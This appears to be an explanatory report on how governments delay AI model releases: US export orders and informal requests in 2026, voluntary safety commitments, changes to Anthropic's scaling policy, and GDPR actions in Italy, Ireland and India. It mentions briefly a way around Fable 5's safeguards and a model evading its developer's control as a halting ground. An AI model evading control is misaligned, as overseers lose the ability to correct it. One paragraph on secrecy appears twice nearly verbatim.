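# Government pressure on AI companies over when to release models: voluntary commitments, informal requests and orders

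## The ways a government can affect a release date

In June 2026 two American AI companies held back their newest models, one under a United States government order and the other at the government's request. On 12 June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received an export-control letter from the Commerce Department and within hours withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disagreed with the directive but was complying. On 26 June OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted its order on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, and OpenAI set its general launch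 for 9 July, as Holmberg reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The order delayed Anthropic by a little under three weeks and the request delayed OpenAI by about two.

Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No federal law in the United States requires them to get permission before a launch. Officials worried about a launch have instead relied on promises, requests, and powers that Congress granted for other purposes. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires and no court will enforce as such. Informal direction is a request or objection that creates no legal duty but comes from people who have other powers over the company. Americans call it jawboning when officials use persuasion or threats instead of a formal order.

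### What counts as a release

A model rarely has a single release date. The developer's own staff use it first, often for months. Then a few chosen outsiders get a limited preview. Paid API access lets customers send requests from their own software to the model on the developer's servers. A public product such as ChatGPT makes the model available to anyone with an account. Finally, the developer can publish the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

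Companies mix these forms. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, chosen partners could use the model during the preview through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but ChatGPT users could not use it. A release that starts with a few users and reaches the public later is called a staged release.

Publishing a model's weights is the only form of release that nobody can undo. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can end access, as Anthropic did in an evening. Once other people have downloaded them, each has a complete working model that they can copy, run offline and retrain to remove its safeguards. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot disable the copies. If a government discovers a danger after that point, there is very little it can usefully ask the company to do, so any pressure has to come before the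 launch.

A rule's effect on the release date also depends on which form of release it refers to. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, under which developers may choose to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order sets the access period at up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which would normally mean the limited preview. A company that took the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview would release the model to the public 44 days after giving the government access. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, described the arrangement as a review 30 days before release, and Fortune (2026) wrote of up to 30 days before "broader release".

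### The levers, from weakest to strongest

A public promise is the weakest way for a government to affect a release date. Any official senior enough to convene chief executives can ask for one. For example, on 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on an external auditor by the end of the month and a target of 31 January 2027 for an independent board committee to meet. A company that declines to sign loses some goodwill, while one that signs and then misses a date faces awkward questions, because outsiders can see that it broke its promise.

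A testing agreement gives a government body access to a model before its release. In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government reorganised and renamed in autumn 2026. In Britain it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements too. A company that refuses loses little directly except a skilled outside search for flaws. Before the June cases, the blogger thezvi observed in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that CAISI's tests had so far carried no consequences, but that the government could still use the results to decide to stop a release.

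Officials can also simply state a preference. In spring 2026 the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. As thezvi noted, it was not clear that the White House had any legal say in the matter, but Anthropic held back anyway, so nobody learned what would have happened if it had refused. The consequences of refusing an informal request usually remain unknown, and that uncertainty is a large part of why such requests work.

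A request to limit a model's customers involves officials more deeply in the company's business than a plain objection to the release, because they can decide on each customer separately. The Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, both part of the White House, made such a request for GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the first group at around 20 companies. The restriction also burdens the firms left waiting. Officials again stated no penalty for refusing, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

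Any agency with a large enough budget, above all the Defense Department, can use its purchasing to press AI companies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted by thezvi, argued that Washington may not need a statute on model review, because it can make cooperation with testing a condition of selling to federal agencies. Samuel Roland replied that exclusion looked like a weak threat, since Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon and carried on. Tillipman answered that the other companies had accepted the government's terms. Both can be right, because the strength of the threat depends largely on how much the contracts are worth to the company. The threat grows if the government also labels the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, because that shuts the company out of certain contracts.

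A licence requirement is legally binding, and wilful breach is a crime. In the United States, the power to impose one belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. As Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the bureau can send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a certain export, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. The law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"), so a letter can apply even to internal use by a company's own foreign staff.

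How clearly export controls apply depends on the form of release. Rozenshtein argues that they apply most clearly to model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But customers who use a model through an API never receive the weights, and it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law covered it.

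The strongest power a government can have over a release is a statute that lets an agency or a court forbid it. Only a legislature can pass one, and the legislature sets the penalty for defiance. Congress had several versions before it in 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a model shut down in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic circulated its own draft, summarised in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Under it, the government could stop a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage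 or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, and only if the danger came from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the suspension, and no other agency could act alone. None of these was law at the start of December. At that point, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the sponsor of another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still reworking her text.

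Governments can also stretch old laws to cover AI. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make AI companies disclose test results. Trump scrapped that requirement and had not invoked the act himself by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

This ranking is by formal strength, which does not always match the severity of the consequences for refusing. A company with no federal contracts can disregard pressure through procurement but still fear the consequences of refusing an informal request made by phone.

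### Three questions for each case

Because the labels mislead, it helps to ask in every episode whether the company has a legal duty to comply, whether the government has stated or implied a penalty, and whether the company has a way to contest the government's action.

Under the June executive order, a developer that stays out of the review breaks no law, because section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. The developer may still face penalties under other laws, because section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already hold under them, including export control. The Commerce Department used its export control power against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Section 5(c) contains the usual clause that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer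 could not base a legal challenge on the order itself.

Implied penalties are the hardest of the three to prove, since officials seldom spell them out and companies have reasons to keep quiet. The best evidence is usually what officials did to the last company that refused. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5 or pull the model, and that the export order followed Anthropic's refusal. If his account is accurate, every company that later received a request from the same administration had an example of what could follow a refusal, even if no one mentioned it.

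Contesting a request is oddly harder than contesting an order. A company that gets an order can apply for the licence, argue with the department or go to court, with whatever chance of success. A company that gets a request has no decision to appeal. The White House told reporters in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6, and on that description there was nothing for a judge to review. (American courts do treat some informal threats as unlawful coercion, under a First Amendment test.)

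The same request can affect a company's decision differently in different circumstances. In an invented example, a company called Larch plans to launch a model on Monday. On Friday, a scientist at a government testing institute writes, "Please wait two weeks." Her team has seen something odd in the model's answers about power-grid software and wants to finish its tests. Larch has no duty to wait, and the institute can't punish it for going ahead. If Larch launches on Monday, it does so without the remaining test results. It can base its decision on how likely the tests are to find something it would want to fix.

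Suppose instead that the message comes from the official who grants export licences. Larch still has no duty to wait, but this official could order a delay by sending an "is informed" letter on Monday evening, and he is also reviewing Larch's application for an overseas data centre. He mentions neither, so Larch's lawyers have to estimate how likely an order is. Assume that every week off the market is equally harmful and that an order would last twelve weeks. Larch would certainly lose two weeks by waiting, while its expected loss from refusing is twelve weeks times the chance of an order. Refusing is therefore worse if Larch thinks that chance is above one in six, even if the official never considered sending a letter. If Larch waits, outsiders will see only that it chose to postpone the release.

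The tester and the licensing official in the example are slightly less distinct in practice. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security both belong to the Commerce Department, so a company could reasonably read a tester's email as coming partly from the licensing official.

### For and against informal direction

The usual argument for informal requests is speed. A model can go from a private preview to millions of users in a day, while a statute takes years. This is a good argument against waiting for Congress, but a weaker one for choosing requests over orders, since the letter to Anthropic took effect within hours. A request can also do less damage than an order. OpenAI kept its first customers and a route to a general launch. Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards called the process "very productive".

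Some of the reasons for a delay also have to stay secret, because an official who published the details of an unpatched flaw would be helping attackers. I think this justifies secrecy about the evidence much more than about the criteria, since a government can say what degree of danger warrants a delay without describing the attack.

A government also has to keep some of its reasons for a delay secret, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But this justifies withholding the evidence much better than withholding the criteria, because a government can say what degree of danger warrants a delay without describing the attack.

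The last argument in favour is that officials had no better option. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that the Trump administration's approach was right "given where things are", but that the country should never have reached that point. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) support a formal review in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, but they concede that a company that takes part ships later than a rival that does not, and they doubt that CAISI has the staff for the work. CAISI's budget was $15 million in July 2026, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year.

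Critics' first objection is the lack of published criteria. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies that have not seen the standard cannot plan a launch around it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied any standard. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, accepted in an interview with Gold that the government may recall dangerous models, but called its methods "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

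Without criteria or an appeal, unequal treatment is hard to prove or rule out. A source told Gold that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos, yet OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order. The reason may be timing, since Fable 5 was already on public sale when officials learned of a way around its safeguards, and GPT-5.6 had not launched. It may also be the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, describes a hypothetical in which officials give one political party early access to a model before an election and secretly deny it to the other. No evidence suggests that anything like this has happened, but under an unpublished procedure a company or a voter would have no dependable way to find out.

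## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 and how far companies kept them

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop and release AI. Eight more companies signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The text of the commitments set no penalty for breaking them. The companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

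### What the promises require before a launch

The preamble to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) has the broadest language, giving companies a duty to check that a product is safe before the public can use it. The numbered promises are narrower. The first commits companies to red-teaming (having people attack a model to find out how it can go wrong) "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The sixth commits them to publishing a report on each significant release, covering the safety tests, the model's limitations and the red-teaming results.

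Neither promise specifies a test result that would stop a launch. A company that finds a serious flaw, describes it in the report and launches anyway has arguably kept both, even if it has failed the duty in the preamble. It has to wait only for its own tests, and it decides how long those last. The text also sets no deadline for the report, so a company that publishes it a month after the launch can still claim to have kept its word, although people who used the model during that month could not read the report first.

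The companies promised very little to the government itself. They agreed to "work toward information sharing" with governments and each other, which does not require any company to hand over a model. Their promise to protect model weights covers only unreleased weights, so a company can still choose to publish them.

The promises about particular models also have a narrow scope, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted within days. They apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text mentions GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises cover practically every frontier model since then if "current" means July 2023, but only models that beat all their rivals if it means the day of the launch. The September signatories' version applies to any model more powerful than the company's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025)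 report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The policy database AGORA keeps a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In paragraph IV the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risks below those thresholds. The White House commitments contain no comparable promise to hold back a model. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul promise,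 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

But the company controls every step that leads to the wait. It picks the thresholds, tests its own model and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. The text provides only for input on the thresholds from a company's home government, "as appropriate", although Infosecurity Magazine described them as "agreed-upon", which suggests a joint decision. The opening paragraph also allows signatories' approaches to all eight numbered paragraphs to "evolve", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Since paragraph IV is one of the eight, a company could weaken its own promise to halt and still comply with the text if it explained the change publicly.

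### Agreements to let governments test models

Neither set of promises guarantees a government access to the model itself, so access depends on separate testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. According to Wang and colleagues, these let the institute access the companies' models directly and assess the risks.

When CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so the testers can measure what the model can do even where the public version might refuse to answer. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

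NIST described no waiting period and no power to approve or refuse a launch, so a company can launch before its test result arrives. NIST said the agreements would support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the company to decide what to do with a bad result. The 40 tests are good evidence that companies gave the government access, but NIST gave no figure for launches that a test had changed or delayed.

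The government can also change the terms without a new law, just as the testing began without one. NIST said that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Britain's position was weaker still, even though it had helped to arrange the Seoul commitments. Under them, signatories are expected to share information too sensitive to publish with trusted parties such as their "home governments", defined as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. An American company could therefore refuse to show UK AISI a model before release without breaking the commitments. UK AISI had to rely on agreements with individual companies and on their goodwill, and in 2026 it lost access to new models.

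### How far companies kept the White House promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, making 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

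The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, although even the September group had more than 15 months to publish something. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway.

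The results for individual indicators fit that suspicion. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming across all the risks that the text lists, and only they got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their memoranda with the US institute.

Companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits its other figures, because the remaining five companies each earned at most two of the three available points, so the average cannot exceed 21%.

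A low score is rather weak evidence of a broken promise. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not proof that they were keeping the other commitments. A company could protect its model weights extremely well and still score zero because it chose not to describe its security measures. A high score can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even where a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers also note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

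The study has a more basic limit as evidence about release dates, because none of its 30 indicators measures timing. A company could get full marks even if it had never held back a model and had published every report after launch. The scores are informative about what companies disclosed, but not about whether a promise ever delayed a release.

In an earlier review for MIT Technology Review, summarised by Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories how far they had kept their commitments, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and on watermarks for AI-generated content, but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting. The two reviews reached similar findings by quite different methods, though both relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

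The Seoul promises would be harder to score in the same way because each company wrote its own thresholds. Each company would need a separate scoring standard, which would have to change whenever the company revised its framework.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic made such a revision in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had been far more specific than the Seoul text about when the company would stop development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

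Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and matched each to a set of safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, it would treat the model as if it had.

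If the company could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were inadequate, it would replace the model with a weaker one. It would also pause the training of any model of comparable or greater capability until the required security was ready.

This promise had weak points from the start. The chief executive and one other officer could approve the interim measures themselves. A commenter in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion of the 2024 version on the forum LessWrong, thought the interim measures could permit "more or less indefinite deployment" of a model without the full safeguards. A footnote in version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection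 and put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding safeguards are among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress. It will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. A new model does not need its own full report, but if it is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic will explain publicly how it changes the analysis.

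Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

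Neither promise applies, however, if Anthropic and two competitors are close together and one of the competitors is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. Anthropic said that a race of this kind had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise for the situation in which a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. In April 2026 the company clarified on its policy page that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as it would be with no policy at all.

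One reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. In its announcement, the company added that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The company also cited slow government action and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. RAND, a research institute, had judged its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

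A pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors keep going, but that was also true in 2023, and the old footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards once a reckless rival was at or near a threshold. The new policy removes its general promise to pause before any such rival has appeared. Ambiguous tests are also a poor reason for dropping the pause, because the old policy required the company to assume the worst when in doubt. The ambiguity did weaken Anthropic's hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act.

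In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any AI company's safety promises. In the company's defence, it announced the change openly and gave its reasons at length. Its rules had always allowed amendments, which the board approves after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing any government's agreement.

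The change also affected Anthropic's promises to governments. The company had written in version 2.2 that the policy helped satisfy both its White House and Seoul commitments. Rewriting the policy therefore changed its response to the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks it could not contain. Since Anthropic published the new approach and its reasons, it probably stayed within the clause that lets approaches evolve. Critics can fairly reply that governments could never rely on a promise with such a clause.

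Anthropic had previously changed a testing deadline after missing it. In the first-year review on its policy page, it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The longer interval may well have been better science, and the company disclosed the lapse itself. A regulated company would have needed someone else's permission to extend a legal deadline.

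### Whether the promises led to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can argue that a promise may be useful even if it never stops a launch. Anthropic says it developed better filters for weapons-related content to meet its own ASL-3 standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The US government also got early access to models through agreements that companies were free to refuse, and its testers gained experience from more than 40 evaluations while Congress had passed no law on the subject.

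Anthropic says the companies' promises became the basis of legislation, citing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. By its account, all three began to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as companies had already been doing. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also calls the company frameworks a foundation for these laws. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and legislators might have demanded such documents anyway, but the required frameworks resemble the voluntary ones closely enough that some influence is likely.

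On this account, the laws mainly require companies to have a plan and publish it, which is a weaker duty than having to wait until someone outside the company is satisfied. California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty against a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so a promise in that framework has legal force for as long as it stays there. The developer can still revise the framework if it publishes the change and a justification. New York's act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European code has the firmest backing of the three because it is part of a binding regime.

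These laws did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its general promise to pause. The company meets such requirements through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary text. By July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0, the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

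Those who drafted the 2023 commitments expected a federal statute to replace them, but none did. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the companies' commitments. When American officials wanted to delay particular models in 2026, no company had promised to wait for their approval.

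## Launches delayed by regulators in Ireland, Italy and India

In 2023, European regulators could already delay an AI product without any promise from its developer, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data across the European Union. Developers train chatbots on text that contains personal data and collect more from users' conversations. The GDPR does not require approval before a launch, but Article 58(2)(f) lets a national data protection authority limit or ban a particular use of personal data. Serious breaches can also bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

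In March 2024, India's technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing untested models. It dropped the demand about two weeks later.

### Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an urgent procedure to restrict OpenAI's processing of personal data. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) cites Article 58(2)(f) as the legal basis and records that the authority's board ratified the order on 8 April. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the order covered people in Italy and took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. It blocked Italian users and told the authority it was willing to cooperate.

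The order formally restricted only the use of data. OpenAI could hardly offer ChatGPT to people in Italy without processing their data, so in practice the order took the chatbot off the Italian market.

On 11 April the Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions for lifting the restriction, according to its *ChatGPT* press release. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data and show it to Italian users before they signed up. It could no longer justify training on users' data by citing its contract with them, and had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires a company to weigh its own interest against people's rights. It also had to give people a way to object to the use of their data and to get false statements about themselves corrected or deleted. Finally, it had to add an age check at registration and submit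 a plan for a stronger one by 31 May.

None of this required OpenAI to retrain its model. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after the block.

The investigation continued, and on 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in decision no. 755. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the authority found OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for the training and had not properly informed users. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of a 20 March 2023 data breach, and ordered the company to run a public awareness campaign.

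On 21 March 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the decision that imposed the fine, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision in full. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). In cross-border cases, the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European base, and OpenAI had set up such a base in Ireland during the Italian investigation. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

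The judgment came almost three years after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy, and it concerned the fine, not the emergency order. OpenAI could recover the €15 million through the courts, but it could not recover the four weeks in which Italians had no access to ChatGPT. The emergency power was therefore a more serious threat than the fine to a company about to launch a product, even though the fine led to more litigation.

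### Ireland's questions to Google

Google and Meta both have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority. Its objections can affect a launch across the whole EU.

In June 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to launch its chatbot, Bard, in the EU that week. Deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, according to Silicon Republic. The GDPR requires companies to write this assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The DPC asked for the assessment and answers to further questions "as a matter of urgency", The Decoder reported. Google postponed the launch.

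Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, a month later. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) quotes a spokesperson for Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) as saying that Google had made several changes before the launch, in particular to transparency and user controls. Users could find out how Google used their data and opt out of some uses.

The delay was about as long as ChatGPT's absence from Italy, although the DPC had issued no order and announced no penalty. Less than three months earlier, Google had seen ChatGPT go offline in Italy almost at once after another authority issued an order that the DPC also had the power to issue. No public evidence shows how much that affected Google's decision. Google may simply have found it easier to send the documents than to start a dispute over them, especially as the DPC was asking about an existing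 duty.

### Ireland's request to Meta

Meta's delay lasted much longer. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. After the DPC raised concerns, Meta announced a pause on 14 June.

The DPC and Meta described the pause differently. The DPC (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta" and said it followed intensive engagement. Meta said the DPC, acting for Europe's data protection authorities, had asked it to delay. The company was "disappointed" by the request and "highly confident" that its approach was legal, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024). In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), a post on its own site, Meta complained that Google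 and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. The British regulator, the ICO, was more direct than the DPC about its own part, saying in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) that Meta had responded to "our request to pause and review" the plans.

The difference in wording matters legally because the GDPR lets a company challenge an authority's legally binding decision in court, and the DPC had not made one. To get one, Meta would probably have had to start training and wait for the DPC to forbid it. Meta had good reason to take the risk of an order or a fine seriously, since the DPC had fined it €1.2 billion in May 2023 for transferring data to the United States.

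The request was about training, but it also delayed a product. The Decoder's *Meta disappointed that Meta AI can't launch in Europe* reported Meta's statement that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", and so couldn't launch its Meta AI assistant there at the time. Delaying the launch was partly a commercial choice, since by Meta's own account a weaker version was possible.

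The DPC (2025) reports that in September 2024 it asked the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities meet, for a formal opinion on AI training. The board issued general criteria in December. Meta then revised its plan and submitted new documents. After other authorities commented, the DPC recommended further changes. Meta gave users longer notice and an easier objection form, removed identifying details from some data, and added filters to the training data and the model's output. It planned to begin training on 27 May 2025, more than eleven months after the pause.

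Meta could go ahead, but the DPC did not describe this outcome as an approval, and Meta was still responsible for complying with the law. The DPC said it would keep monitoring Meta and required a report, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards worked.

Much of the delay came from regulators working out how an old law applied to a new use of data. Arnal (2025) argues in *AI at Risk in the EU*, with Meta as the main example, that such delays are caused by how the GDPR is implemented, not by the regulation itself. Britain kept broadly the same rules after leaving the EU, but Arnal says it quickly determined that Meta could train its model. This suggests that legal backing can explain why Meta stopped, but not why it waited so long in the EU.

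GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies released 11% of these models later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all, and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

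These attributions rely on public sources, so they may give too much weight to the explanations companies gave. A company that isn't ready to launch has some incentive to blame a regulator. The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. GovAI found only one such case in the EU, a 71-day delay for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and developers there could use that model through the API from the start.

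### India's permission requirement

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms an advisory. According to the text in LatestLY's *Seek nod before launching AI models in India*, anyone offering an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model to users in India was first to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India". The ministry also wanted companies to label such models and suggested a pop-up warning users that the answers might be wrong. It also told platforms to prevent bias.

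*MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), an analysis by the Indian law firm JSA, links the advisory to a row over Google's Gemini chatbot, whose answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi had angered the government. The ministry had also issued an advisory on deepfakes in December 2023, and a general election was weeks away.

MeitY's permission requirement went further than anything in the Irish or Italian cases. The DPC had asked two companies about particular plans, but MeitY addressed a whole industry and did not define "unreliable". Since every language model makes mistakes, a cautious lawyer could have read the requirement as covering all language models.

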